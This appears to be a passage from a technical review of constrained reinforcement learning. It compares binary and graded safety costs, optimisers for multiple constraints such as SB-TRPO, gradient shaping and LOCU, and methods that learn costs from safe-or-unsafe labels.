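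Both numbers can rise together because a robot that stops well short of an obstacle fails the task at no safety cost. In TurtleBot-Nav, at least 54% of the graded agent's episodes had no violation. Its average cost of 6.90 therefore came from at most 46% of its episodes, which averaged at least 15 violating steps each. The binary agent's average cost of 2.80 could be spread over as many as 69% of its episodes, at about 4 steps each. It is unclear from these two measures which agent had more episodes with a violation, because an unsuccessful episode may or may not include one.

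Tayal and Nambi think the binary signal makes the gate switch to safety too early, which keeps the robot out of places where it could work safely. Some of this may come from the choice of −5. For a robot on course to collide in $k$ steps, the critic's correct value under the discounted rule is

$$V_k = 1 - 6\gamma^k$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, this value is negative up to 178 steps before the collision. If the signal were +1 and −1, the 6 would become a 2, and the value would be negative only up to 68 steps before. Training episodes in TurtleBot-Nav last at most 100 steps, so this difference could matter a lot. The difference depends on the size of the collision penalty, and both versions of the signal are binary.

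The gate's threshold also affects safety. In a fifth environment, which simulates a car seen from above, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.15 cut the safety cost from 4.24 to 0.08, while success fell only from 0.42 to 0.41. Because the binary and graded signals have different scales, the same threshold may make one agent more cautious than the other.

The two signals differ in source as well as form. The binary signal marks collisions, while the graded one comes from a model's ratings of images, which were not very accurate. On frames from before contact, the model scored 0.608 at telling safe from unsafe, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A smaller model scored at most 0.550, yet the agent trained on its ratings succeeded in 56% of test episodes, compared with 54% for the agent trained on the larger model's ratings. Its safety cost was somewhat higher, at 7.59 against 6.90. If fine distinctions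 near obstacles had produced the gain in success, less accurate ratings should have reduced that gain.

Tayal and Nambi did not include the simulated car when they compared binary and graded signals, though it would have allowed a cleaner comparison. Its simulator provides the true distance to obstacles, and reducing that distance to two values would have given a binary signal from the same source. An agent trained on the true distance succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 32% for one trained on the model's ratings.

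### An unreported comparison in CRAX

CRAX's indicator and severity costs for speeding use the same simulator and reward, but Tomilin and colleagues don't report how the two compare. Testing this would take fairly little computing time. At CRAX's peak speed of about 340,000 steps per second for the humanoid robot, simulating ten runs of 500 million steps with each cost would take about eight hours on one graphics processor.

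Changing only the cost setting would not make the comparison fair, though, because the usual budget of 25 would permit different amounts of speeding under the two costs. With a severity weight of 1, an agent that exceeds the speed limit by 0.0125 metres per second at every step of a 2,000-step episode has a total severity cost of 25, which meets the budget, but a total indicator cost of 2,000.

### Is the optimiser at fault?

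Kanwar and colleagues instead attribute the failures at a budget of zero to existing algorithms, which they say handle strict limits badly. When CPO cannot find a nearby policy that meets the budget, it ignores reward and only reduces cost. This often produces a policy that is safe but accomplishes little. Improving on that policy usually requires a temporary rise in cost, which CPO does not allow, so it gets stuck.

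Their algorithm, SB-TRPO, requires less cost reduction at each update. It first computes two steps of limited size, $\Delta_c$, which reduces the predicted cost as much as possible, and $\Delta_r$, which raises the predicted reward as much as possible. It then mixes them:

$$\Delta = (1 - \mu) \, \Delta_r + \mu \, \Delta_c$$

The algorithm chooses the smallest $\mu$ that achieves a set fraction $\beta$ of the greatest possible cost reduction. Kanwar and colleagues used $\beta = 0.75$. If $\Delta_c$ would lower the cost by 2 and $\Delta_r$ would raise it by 1, the mixture must lower the cost by at least 1.5. The smallest $\mu$ that does this satisfies $2\mu - (1 - \mu) = 1.5$, so $\mu \approx 0.83$ and the remaining 17% of the weight goes to reward. With $\beta = 1$, the idealised version of the method becomes CPO.

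SB-TRPO was compared with 11 other algorithms on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, using the benchmark's own costs and a budget of zero. Safety probability is the share of episodes without a violation. Safe reward is the average reward when every episode with a violation counts as zero.

| Task | Measure | SB-TRPO | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | Safety probability | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.47 |
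| | Safe reward | 1.6 | −1.3 | 1.3 |
| Car Goal | Safety probability | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| | Safe reward | 1.4 | −0.73 | 1.2 |
| Car Circle | Safety probability | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| | Safe reward | 7.5 | 0.96 | 7.5 |
| Hopper Velocity | Safety probability | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.58 |
| | Safe reward | 860 | 880 | 510 |

In the two Goal tasks, CPO was the safest of these three but earned negative reward. SB-TRPO was safer than PPO-Lagrangian and earned more reward. In Car Circle, SB-TRPO was as safe as CPO and earned nearly eight times as much reward. A better optimiser can therefore improve the balance between safety and reward without changing the cost.

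SB-TRPO did not eliminate violations. In Point Goal, about a third of its episodes contained one, and its average cost was 18. The agents in He et al. reached zero violations, but in environments with only one kind of obstacle, so the results don't show whether changing the cost or the optimiser helps more.

The two explanations are also compatible. SB-TRPO has no critics. When Kanwar and colleagues added them in Point Goal, reward rose from 2.4 to 5.0, but cost rose from 18 to 25. They think sparse binary costs give the cost critic weak or late feedback about rare violations, while the reward critic is fairly accurate, so the agent gradually learns riskier behaviour. A denser cost might correct this imbalance, but they did not try one.

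Tayal and Nambi provide some evidence that the signal and the optimiser both matter. In TurtleBot-Nav, they kept the graded signal and the trained critic but replaced the gate with a Lagrangian-style penalty. Success fell from 0.54 to 0.33, close to the 0.31 they got with the gate and the binary signal. In that environment, the graded signal helped little without the gate. They did not report results for the binary signal with the penalty, which would have shown whether the graded signal helped at all.

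Another option is to grade the penalty in the training objective and leave the environment's cost alone. In *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey point out that some earlier methods apply no penalty until the agent exceeds its budget. If $z$ is the predicted excess over the budget, their penalty is

$$p(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z \ge 0 \\ \alpha \, (e^{z/\alpha} - 1) & \text{if } z < 0 \end{cases}$$

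An agent just under its budget still benefits from reducing its cost, but the benefit shrinks as its cost falls further below the budget. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the incentive is 37% of full strength at 0.5 below the budget and 2% at 2 below. On speed-limit tasks with a budget of 25, the method stayed within the budget and earned more reward than most of the alternatives. Two algorithms earned more reward with some robots but struggled to meet the budget.

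This makes the penalty start earlier, much as a proximity cost does, but the penalty depends on the agent's total cost rather than its distance from danger. If a training round contains no violations, the graded penalty still doesn't identify which paths were near misses.

### What a clean test would hold fixed

A proximity cost differs from an indicator in two ways, because it starts earlier and it takes more than two values. Testing these separately takes four costs:

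| | Starts at the edge | Starts at distance $w$ outside |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | $\mathbf{1}[x < R]$ | $\mathbf{1}[x < R + w]$ |
| Graded | $\max(0, R - x)$ | $\max(0, R + w - x)$ |

If both costs in the right-hand column reduced violations equally, an earlier warning would be enough, and the designer could mark a larger hazard area instead of grading the cost. If only the graded cost reduced them, its extra values would matter. All four costs should be calculated from the same simulated distance so that none relies on more accurate data than the others.

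The costs also need to be comparable in size. Otherwise, one agent may learn more cautious behaviour just because its penalties are larger, as may have happened with the two costs for approaching a hazard. One way to make the costs comparable is to divide each by its average under the same untrained policy.

The budget is harder to hold fixed. A budget of zero allows the same policies under the two costs that start at the hazard's edge, but fewer policies under the two that start outside it. To avoid this, the experimenter could train each agent's cost critic on the cost being tested, but adjust every agent's multiplier based on the number of steps spent inside the hazard. All four agents would then have the same budget of violating steps, and the cost would affect only how they learn to meet it. The experimenter should also choose a budget that an unconstrained agent exceeds, since otherwise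 the constraint has no effect.

Even then, one agent might earn more reward and commit more violations than another, as in TurtleBot-Nav. Training each agent at several budgets would show whether one type of cost gives more reward at the same level of safety. Kanwar and colleagues similarly varied $\beta$ in their optimiser from 0.6 to 0.9, and their agents' reward fell nearly linearly as safety rose.

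Every cost should be tested with the same optimiser, network sizes, number of training steps and amount of tuning. Even minor settings can have large effects. In Tomilin and colleagues' Push task, tightening the limit on how far one update can change the policy raised a Lagrangian method's reward from 25 to 81 at about the same cost. Repeating the test with a second optimiser would show whether the result depends on the algorithm, as it did for CPO and PPO-Lagrangian.

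The test also needs enough training runs. Tomilin and colleagues found that the 95% confidence interval around an average score was about ±90% of the average with two runs, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. Three runs can agree by chance, and in two of their tasks the interval was narrower with 3 runs than with 20.

Finally, every agent should face the same test layouts and the same measures, whichever cost it trained on. These should include reward, the number of violating steps, the share of episodes with any violation, and the total and greatest depth, because no single measure can replace the rest. Milosevic and colleagues use a profile that gives the probability that the accumulated cost reaches each possible level. A similar profile for violating steps would distinguish frequent short violations from rare long ones. A second profile for depth would show whether agents trained on a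 severity cost make shallower violations, even if they make as many.

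## Does it help to keep the constraints separate during training?

If each constraint has its own critic, budget and multiplier, training can penalise hazards more heavily without changing the penalty for touching vases. Experiments suggest that separation alone is not enough, because agents with fully separate costs have still failed their tasks or exceeded their budgets. Later methods have mostly tried to improve how training combines the corrections from the different constraints.

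### What each extra constraint adds

Even when the costs are kept separate, the training program weights them by their multipliers and scores each action with a single number. The policy therefore needs only one gradient per update, however many constraints there are, and most of the extra computation goes to the critics. Roy and colleagues used seven critics for a game character with five constraints: one for the reward, five for the constraints and one for an extra requirement described below.

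Methods that compare the constraints' corrections take more computation because they need a separate gradient for each constraint. The method in *LOCU* (Lim and Yoo, 2026) needs seven gradients for six constraints and the reward, while a combined cost would need two. Each gradient takes several passes through the data. Comparing every pair of gradients, which the method also does, adds little computation.

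Separate budgets also make the multipliers noisier. Roy and colleagues updated their multipliers every 2,000 steps, using only that batch. Their limit for standing on lava was 1% of the time, or 20 steps per batch. Suppose a character exactly at that limit crosses lava for 10 steps at a time, and the crossings occur independently. A batch then contains two crossings on average, but about one batch in seven contains none, and about one in seven contains four or more, at least double the limit. If three such constraints shared a summed cost, a batch would contain six violations on average, and only about one in 400 would contain none.

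A larger batch reduces this noise but includes more data from earlier policies. When Roy and colleagues updated the multipliers very often from such large batches, the multipliers overshot and did not settle easily.

### Five constraints at once

Roy and colleagues turned to adjustable multipliers after finding that fixed penalties rarely worked for two constraints and never for three. Their character had to reach a goal under five constraints, each with its own indicator cost and limit. It could spend at most 10% of its time looking away from a marker, 40% off the ground, and 1% each on lava, above a speed limit, and low on energy.

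When trained with one constraint at a time, the character met the limit and reached the goal in every case. With all five at once, it stayed within the limits but failed the task entirely. It had settled into a trivial behaviour that was hard to leave without breaking a constraint.

Training used separate critics and multipliers for the constraints, and the character could observe its own violation rate for each constraint so far in the episode. Even with this information, training could not easily turn this safe but useless policy into one that was both safe and useful.

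Roy and colleagues also demonstrated the problem of runaway multipliers, mentioned earlier, by requiring a character never to touch the ground, which was impossible, and replacing this with a feasible requirement after 7.5 million steps. With ordinary multipliers, the penalty kept growing until the critics' errors exploded and performance collapsed. Normalised multipliers prevented this by making all the weights add up to 1:

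$$\lambda_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{a_0} + \sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad \lambda_0 = 1 - \sum_k \lambda_k$$

Here $\lambda_0$ is the weight on reward, $a_0$ is a constant, and training adjusts the numbers $z_k$. Suppose $a_0 = 0$ and there are five constraints. If every $z_k$ is 0, reward has a sixth of the weight, or about 17%. If three constraints remain unmet and their $z_k$ rise to 5, reward's share falls to about 0.2%. The updates stay a reasonable size, but the task has almost no effect on them. A normalised weight also never reaches zero, so even a constraint that the character easily satisfies keeps some influence.

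Roy and colleagues solved this by making success a constraint too. The character had to reach its goal in at least 99% of episodes, and the weight on success, $\lambda_s$, rose while the character fell short of that rate. With this addition, it learned to meet all five limits and reach the goal.

Success is a sparse signal, however, because the character gets credit only when it arrives. The main reward also gives credit for getting closer, so Roy and colleagues let it borrow the weight on success:

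$$\tilde\lambda_0 = \max(\lambda_0, \lambda_s)$$

They call this a bootstrap constraint. If the reward's own weight is 0.002 and the weight on success, $\lambda_s$, is 0.25, the reward gets a weight of 0.25. Once the character succeeds often enough, $\lambda_s$ falls and the reward returns to its own weight. The character learned the task much faster this way. The method also worked in a much larger game world with four constraints, where training took up to 50 million steps and the required success rate was 80%.

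The success constraint works by encouraging the character to try policies that break the other limits. This is harmless in a video game but could do harm on a physical robot. Li and colleagues' algorithm keeps every policy used during training within each constraint's limit, with high probability. The strongest version needs to start from a known policy strictly within every limit, and the theory covers only problems with a finite number of states and actions.

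### Choosing which corrections to apply

Yao and colleagues developed gradient shaping, which changes how training combines the constraints' gradients. At each update, the method filters out constraints that conflict with or duplicate others, then applies the correction for one of the remaining constraints.

The program puts the constraints in random order and keeps the first. It then goes through the rest in order, keeping each one only if the cosine between its gradient and the gradient of every constraint already kept lies between $-\sigma$ (the conflict threshold) and $\kappa$ (the redundancy threshold). Finally, the program picks one of the kept constraints at random and multiplies that constraint's correction by its multiplier and by the fraction of constraints kept.

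Suppose the corrections for a simulated car, written as changes to speed and steering, are $(-1, 0)$ for driving too fast, $(1, 0)$ for driving too slowly and $(-0.3, 1)$ for leaving the permitted area. The first two have a cosine of −1, while the third has a cosine of 0.29 with the first and −0.29 with the second. If both thresholds are 0.5, the program always keeps the boundary constraint and whichever speed constraint comes first in the random order. It then applies one of these two corrections at two thirds of its usual strength.

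The two speed corrections would cancel at every update if they had equal weights, but with gradient shaping they cancel only on average, so a single update can make the car faster or slower. The car therefore tries different speeds and collects data about them. This fits Yao and colleagues' explanation that random selection helps agents escape poor policies.

Gradient shaping also weakens the constraints. On average, each correction gets a weight equal to its chance of passing the filter divided by the number of constraints. In this example, the weights are 1/3 for the boundary and 1/6 for each speed limit. If training added the corrections instead, each would have a weight of 1. The multipliers can rise to compensate, but until they do, the agent has more freedom to pursue reward.

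As Yao and colleagues define it, the filter also does not check which constraints are over budget. A constraint the agent already satisfies can therefore come first and exclude one it is violating. Their convergence proof bounds the size of the constraint gradients but does not show that the agent meets its budgets, and the bound gets weaker as the filter removes more constraints.

One study compared gradient shaping with equal weights, min-max training and a version of constraint-rectified policy optimization (CRPO). Min-max training corrects only the constraint that exceeds its budget by the most in raw units, so a cost of 30 with a budget of 20 takes priority over a cost of 5 with a budget of 1.

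CRPO, which Xu, Liang and Lan proposed in 2021, uses no multipliers. According to Moghimi and Ávila Pires, it updates the agent to increase reward if the agent currently meets its constraints, and to reduce violations if it doesn't. Yao and colleagues tested a modified version that uses multipliers and picks a constraint at random for each update, so their results don't show how well the original works.

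| Method | Cost corrections in one update | When reward counts |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | All of them | Always |
| Min-max | The constraint furthest over budget | Always |
| Original CRPO | A violated constraint | Only when no constraint needs correcting |
| Modified CRPO | One constraint at random | Always |
| Gradient shaping | One at random from those kept | Always |

### Which agents stayed within their budgets?

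In the Circle tasks, a simulated ball, car or drone earns reward for following a circular path. The two-constraint versions limit boundary crossings and speeding, and the three-constraint versions also penalise moving too slowly. The table gives the average reward, followed by the worst cost as a multiple of its budget (1 or less is within budget).

| Task | Equal weights | Modified CRPO | Min-max | Gradient shaping |
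|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, 2 constraints | 238 / 1.03 | 279 / 2.21 | 251 / 1.16 | 250 / 1.10 |
| Car, 2 constraints | 142 / 2.05 | 221 / 1.76 | 157 / 1.01 | 217 / 1.11 |
| Drone, 2 constraints | 230 / 0.84 | 425 / 2.21 | 242 / 0.84 | 367 / 0.92 |
| Ball, 3 constraints | 164 / 1.68 | 696 / 2.92 | 99 / 1.81 | 293 / 0.77 |
| Car, 3 constraints | 22 / 2.94 | 213 / 1.46 | 5 / 2.73 | 197 / 0.72 |

Each entry is an average over four learning algorithms. The averages are recalculated from the individual results because several of those Yao and colleagues report don't match their own data. For min-max in the first task, for example, they report an average reward of 201, but the four results average 251. With the corrected figure, min-max earns as much reward in that task as gradient shaping.

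Gradient shaping has a clear advantage with three constraints. It met the limits in 6 of the 8 combinations of robot and algorithm in the last two rows, while min-max and modified CRPO each met them in one and equal weights in none. With two constraints, it was not reliably safer than equal weights. It met the limits in 5 of 12 combinations, compared with 7 for equal weights, though most of its failures were small and it usually earned more reward.

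Modified CRPO often earned the most reward, but usually by breaking the limits. Yao and colleagues think random selection neglects some constraints when others of a similar kind outnumber them. Gradient shaping produced much safer agents, even though its average weights are no higher than those of modified CRPO for the same multipliers, so weaker corrections in modified CRPO can't fully explain the difference.

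The Goal tasks, adapted from Safety-Gymnasium, use a single learning algorithm. A robot must reach a goal without colliding with obstacles or speeding, and the three-constraint versions again add a minimum speed.

| Task | Equal weights | Modified CRPO | Min-max | Gradient shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal, 2 constraints | 1.54 / 1.03 | 18.27 / 1.75 | 6.76 / 1.39 | 16.74 / 0.84 |
| CarGoal, 2 constraints | 0.18 / 1.12 | 31.35 / 1.03 | 2.65 / 1.20 | 30.57 / 1.11 |
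| PointGoal, 3 constraints | 7.26 / 0.85 | 19.11 / 1.68 | 1.35 / 1.19 | 18.09 / 1.04 |
| CarGoal, 3 constraints | −2.22 / 1.28 | 9.75 / 1.93 | −1.15 / 1.63 | 2.22 / 0.98 |

Only three of these 16 results are within budget: gradient shaping in the first and last rows, and equal weights in the third. In the last row, gradient shaping earned a reward of only 2.22, with a standard deviation of 5.20 between runs, so those agents were safe but not very useful. In CarGoal with two constraints, every method exceeded the budget, but modified CRPO came closest to meeting it and earned the most reward.

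### What later methods changed

*LOCU* revisits the three Circle tasks with two constraints. Lim and Yoo found that agents trained with the PPO algorithm couldn't follow the circle reliably, with or without gradient shaping. Yao and colleagues had obtained good rewards in all three tasks using PPO with gradient shaping. One difference is that Lim and Yoo used the steadier multiplier updates of Stooke and colleagues. The benefit of gradient shaping may therefore depend on implementation details.

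Lim and Yoo also object to how gradient shaping decides whether two constraints are similar. Its cosine treats all the policy's parameters alike, although some affect the agent's actions much more than others. Suppose two constraints have gradients $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. Their cosine is 0, so gradient shaping would treat them as independent. But suppose the first parameter affects the policy ten times as strongly as the second. The usual limit on how far one update can change the policy then leaves little room to move the first parameter. Most of the movement has to come from the second, where the constraints disagree, and a cosine that accounts for this is

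$$\frac{1/100 - 1}{1/100 + 1} \approx -0.98$$

*LOCU* uses this second kind of cosine. It ignores a constraint only if the constraint's gradient is close to zero or if, according to a linear approximation, no permitted update could push it over budget. If two constraints are nearly parallel, it uses one to set up the calculation but still enforces both. It then finds the update with the highest predicted reward that keeps every remaining constraint within budget.

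When some constraints are already over budget, it looks for an update that reduces all of them at once. In the earlier example of a car with corrections $(-1, 0)$ for collisions and $(3, 1)$ for slow driving, adding the corrections made collisions more frequent. *LOCU*'s rule gives the direction $(-1, 4)$ instead:

$$(-1, 0) \cdot (-1, 4) = 1, \qquad (3, 1) \cdot (-1, 4) = 1$$

With two constraints, a small step can reduce both costs equally unless their corrections point in exactly opposite directions. Both costs can therefore be reduced in many conflicts that look severe. Finding such a step requires the two separate corrections, but the gradient of a combined cost contains only their sum.

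Lim and Yoo report that their agents met every limit in the two-constraint Circle tasks. Tightening the limits reduced their agents' reward by about 21%, and so did adding near-duplicate constraints. The competing methods lost 26–49% with tighter limits and 13–32% with near-duplicate constraints, and they often violated the limits.

The hardest test in *LOCU* gave a two-legged robot six constraints: balance, height, foot timing, speed, contact with hazards and energy use. At the start of training, the robot exceeded its balance and height limits by a factor of about 30. An earlier method focused mostly on constraints it could barely improve and neglected the ones that most needed correcting. A standard solver given the same gradients as *LOCU* had similar problems, although it reported inaccurate solutions in only 2 of about 24,900 updates. Reformulating the problem in *LOCU*'s coordinates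 brought the solver's results much closer to *LOCU*'s. Both versions had separate gradients, so the difference came from how they used them.

*Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control* (2025) builds on CRPO, which ignores the main task while it corrects a violation. The new method keeps the part of the task's gradient that is perpendicular to the gradients of the violated constraints. For example, suppose the first coordinate is the robot's speed and the second is its steering. If the task favours $(1, 1)$ and safety requires $(-1, 0)$, the method keeps $(0, 1)$, so the robot can improve its steering while it slows down.

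Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, give each violated constraint an extra correction that doesn't have to wait for its multiplier to rise. If $g_i$ is the predicted excess over budget $i$, the effective multiplier is

$$\lambda_i + \alpha_i \, \frac{\max(0, g_i)}{\lVert \nabla g_i \rVert^2}$$

where $\alpha_i$ sets the strength. The correction is larger where the cost changes slowly with the policy's parameters, and smaller where a big step might overshoot. It also doesn't depend on the cost's units. If a designer multiplies a cost and its budget by 10, the extra multiplier falls to a tenth, but the gradient it multiplies becomes ten times larger. This could be useful when one constraint has an indicator cost and another has a depth in metres. However, the method adds the corrections together, so they can still cancel.

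*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) also addresses scale. It uses indicator costs and multipliers in a training method that compares several outputs for the same query rather than using a critic. It puts reward and cost on a common scale before combining them with the multipliers. Suppose that, across the outputs for one query, the reward has a standard deviation of 10 and an indicator cost has a standard deviation of 0.5. With a multiplier of 1, the reward would dominate if the raw values were combined, but normalising each first gives them equal influence.

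### The missing comparison

None of these experiments shows how much agents gain from separate costs, because the competing methods usually use separate costs too. No controlled study appears to have trained the same agent on separate costs, on their sum and on the any-violation cost in the same task.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires come closest to testing this. In the harder Goal task for Car, their agent with separate budgets of 15 for hazards, vase contact and vase motion earned a reward of 14.15, with a total cost of 12.45. Their agent that received only the benchmark's total cost did worse on both measures, with a reward of 12.5 and a cost of 17.2.

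If the budgets were matched, this would be good evidence that separate costs help agents learn. Suppose an agent with separate costs ends training with a total cost of 12.45. A single limit of 12.45 on the total would allow the same policy, along with others that divide the cost differently, so the best policy under that limit would earn at least as much reward. If an agent trained under the single limit earned less, it would have failed to find a better policy that the limit allowed.

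However, the budgets were not matched. The single-cost agent had one budget of 25, while the agent with separate costs had three budgets of 15. Both agents' constraints penalised the excess over budget in each episode rather than limiting the average, so the three budgets could allow a total cost of up to 45 in one episode and may have given the agent with separate costs more freedom. That agent also had a critic for each cost and could observe how much of each budget it had used. The result also depends on the choice of budgets. With budgets of 25 for hazards, 25 for vase motion and zero for vase contact, the agent with separate costs earned a reward of 13.30 at a cost of 19.25, both higher than for the single-cost agent.

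*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* considers constraints that must hold in every state. It argues that using one multiplier for the constraints summed over all states usually makes the agent too cautious in safe states while leaving it unsafe in dangerous ones. The paper compares states rather than kinds of violation, but a similar imbalance could arise between hazards and vases.

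A fair test could first train an agent with separate budgets for hazards and vases, then measure its total summed cost and total any-violation cost. Two more agents would each train on one of these combined costs, with the first agent's total for that cost as the limit. All three would need the same network sizes, amount of tuning and information about their remaining budgets. Recording hazard and vase violations separately for every agent would show whether a combined cost made learning harder, or whether the agent stayed within its limit but favored the violations that earned the most reward.

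## Can a graded cost be learned from safe-or-unsafe labels?

The experiments described so far mostly used simulators that can measure how close the robot is to a hazard. In other settings, there may only be a person or a monitoring system that judges whether the robot behaved safely. A learning program can turn these judgements into a number for every step. That number can indicate when danger builds up and how likely a violation is, but usually not how bad the violation would be or which rule the robot would break.

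### The case for a yes-or-no question

Low, Gong and Kumar (2026), in *TraCeS*, give the example of a car that leaves its lane. Time spent out of the lane is easy to measure, but the same swerve may be acceptable at low speed around a pothole and unacceptable at high speed on a clear road. A designer writing a graded cost for this would have to anticipate potholes, animals, speed and weather, whereas someone watching the drive only has to judge whether it was acceptable.

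In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) argue that the safety judgement should be binary because people find that more intuitive and are less consistent when giving numbers. For consistency, they cite Christiano and colleagues (2017), who had people choose the better of two short clips. That is evidence that people find comparing easier than scoring, but only indirect evidence about safe-or-unsafe labels. Chirra and colleagues' own experiments don't test the claim, because a script produced the labels from the simulator's true cost.

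Their method, RLSF, divides each episode into segments, and the evaluator must mark a segment unsafe if any moment in it was unsafe. They chose this rule because they expect people to be less consistent if they have to weigh the number of unsafe moments. A segment with one unsafe step therefore gets the same label as a segment with fifty, just as the any-violation cost is the same whether one constraint is violated or several.

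### Guaranteed safety from binary labels

Binary labels can be enough to keep an agent safe even while it learns. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) proves this for an algorithm called SABRE. One of the paper's examples is a cleaning robot that must not roll down a staircase.

SABRE starts with a set of candidate rules about which actions are safe in which states. Between episodes, a person labels actions in states the robot has visited, and SABRE discards every rule that contradicts a label. The robot may follow a policy only if all the remaining rules classify the policy's actions as safe. While exploring, the robot earns reward for reaching states where the remaining rules disagree, because labels from those states narrow down the rules.

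Suppose moving towards the stairs is unsafe within some unknown distance. If labels show that it is safe from 1 metre away and unsafe from 0.2 metres, the true limit could be anywhere in between. A robot that has reached 0.8 metres will not move closer until somebody labels that action safe.

Bennett and colleagues show that such a robot never takes an unsafe action and, with high probability, ends up earning nearly as much reward as the best safe policy. The safety guarantee requires that every label is correct, that the true rule is among the candidates, and that the robot knows at least one safe policy, such as standing still. Near-optimal reward also requires a learning algorithm that can reliably maximise any reward, and limits on the complexity of the environment and the rules. Bennett and colleagues call the assumption that the candidates include the true rule a major limitation.

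Reducing the permitted shortfall in reward from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the bound on the number of episodes by at least ten, but only roughly doubles the bound on the number of labels. In a small artificial task with five steps per episode, SABRE took no unsafe actions over 7,000 episodes and needed labels for about 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered. Its final reward was about the same as that of an agent that ignored safety. The candidate rules in this test were all linear and included the true one.

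Binary labels still carry less information than numbers. Suppose the person instead gave a safety score, with positive values meaning safe. Moving forward scores 0.5 at 1 metre from the stairs and 0.4 at 0.9 metres. If the score is linear in distance, it reaches zero at 0.5 metres, so two safe positions are enough to locate the limit. With binary labels, both positions are labelled "safe", and the robot has to get closer to learn more. SABRE recovers the boundary between safe and unsafe actions, but not how far an action is from it.

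### From labelled segments to labelled states

SABRE needs a label for each action it asks about. RLSF can use one label for a whole segment, but then has to work out which states made the segment unsafe. If $p(s_t, a_t)$ is the estimated probability that one state and action are safe, the probability that the whole segment is safe is

$$p(\text{segment}) = \prod_t p(s_t, a_t)$$

Fitting this product directly is unstable for long segments. Even if every step has a 99% chance of being safe, the product over 500 steps is about 0.7%. Chirra and colleagues instead give every state its segment's label and train a classifier on the individual states. Truly unsafe states are always labeled "unsafe", while safe states receive a mix of both labels.

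With enough data, the classifier's estimate for a state is the share of that state's appearances in safe segments. If a safe stretch of floor beside a hazard appears 30 times in safe segments and 70 times in unsafe ones, its estimate is 0.3. RLSF assigns a cost of 1 to any state with an estimate below 0.5, so this safe stretch of floor counts as a violation.

Misclassifying safe states as unsafe makes the agent more cautious. If the feedback covers every state, the learned cost is never lower than the true cost, so a policy within budget under the learned cost is also within budget under the true one. Only one-step segments guarantee that no safe state is misclassified.

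The estimate of 0.3 is graded, but RLSF discards it when it sets the cost to 0 or 1. Using the estimate as a severity cost would be a mistake anyway, because it depends on how the robot behaved when the data were collected. It would rise if the robot learned to drive past the hazard without entering it.

In 7 of 11 environments, RLSF achieved roughly 80% or more of the performance of the best PPO-Lagrangian run with the true cost. However, the Goal and Push tasks used one-step segments because the robot touches small obstacles only briefly, so each label covered a single step, as an indicator cost does. In Point Circle, with one label per episode, RLSF earned an average reward of 36 and violated the constraint in 1.9% of steps. The best run with the true cost earned 45 and violated the constraint in 0.4% of steps.

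A cost learned with one robot also worked for another. Chirra and colleagues learned a cost for the Goal task with the simple Point robot, without readings about the robot's own body, and then used it to train a four-legged robot. That robot earned a reward of 1.20 with a total cost of 37, compared with 1.45 and 41 when trained on the true cost. This gives some support to Ray and colleagues' conjecture that costs transfer well, although they meant transfer between tasks, not robots.

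### Credits that multiply

TraCeS keeps the graded number. It estimates the probability that an episode is still acceptable after each step, and writes it as a product of per-step credits:

$$P_t = q_1 \times q_2 \times \cdots \times q_t, \qquad q_t = \frac{P_t}{P_{t-1}}, \qquad P_0 = 1$$

Each credit $q_t$ lies between 0 and 1, so the probability, which is the product of the credits, cannot rise from one step to the next. This fits rules where a violation cannot be undone. The cost of a step is $-\ln q_t$, which turns the product into a sum that a standard constrained algorithm can use. The table gives a three-step example.

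| Step | Probability still acceptable | Credit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| 3 | 0.171 | 0.90 | 0.11 |

The total cost is 1.77, and $e^{-1.77}$ is about 0.17, the final probability. Step 2 has almost all the cost because the probability falls most there. The episode has probably already failed by step 3, but that step has a low cost because it adds little evidence of a violation.

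The designer sets the budget by choosing what share of episodes must be acceptable. A share of 90% gives a budget of $-\ln 0.9 \approx 0.105$. If the estimates are accurate, any policy within this budget meets the required share, but some policies that meet the share exceed the budget. Suppose 19 episodes in 20 are certain to be acceptable and the other has a 1% chance. About 95% of episodes are then acceptable on average, but the average cost is $(-\ln 0.01)/20 \approx 0.23$, more than twice the budget.

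A small neural network learns the credits from labels that each cover an episode from its first step to some later point. If the first 20 steps are acceptable but the first 40 are not, the violation must have occurred between steps 21 and 40. In most experiments, the network received a label every 20 steps.

In these experiments, the hidden cost was binary, and an episode became unacceptable when it used up a budget of 25. The learned cost usually peaks near the step that uses up this budget. That step may be no worse than the 24 violating steps before it, but it changes the label. Low and colleagues therefore describe the learned cost as a substitute that is useful for control, and do not claim to recover the hidden cost.

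Agents trained this way averaged fewer than 25 violating steps in all eight main tasks. PPO-Lagrangian, which had access to the true cost and budget, exceeded 25 in three of them but earned more reward in seven. With a single label at the end of each episode, the new method stayed within the budget in only two of four tasks. Wrong labels also worsened results in some tasks. With 20% of labels wrong, the average cost for the one-legged Hopper robot rose from 18 to 49.

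Low and colleagues also ran a small test in which a person judged whether a simulated two-legged runner fell within 150 steps. After training on 100 labelled episodes per run, the runner stayed up in 67% of 30 test episodes, compared with 50% for RLSF. The five-episode difference is weak evidence that one method is better, but the test shows that an agent can learn from a real person's binary labels.

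### Spreading one stop signal over earlier steps

A safety supervisor often just stops the robot at the first unsafe step, without scoring anything. The record then contains a single cost of 1 at the end of each stopped episode. In *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026) spread that cost over the steps leading up to the stop. Their agents learn only from recorded episodes, so nobody can request more labels.

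A neural network learns to use the states and actions so far to predict whether an episode will be stopped. The cost of each step is the change in this prediction. At the final step, the program adds a correction so that the costs sum to the original label.

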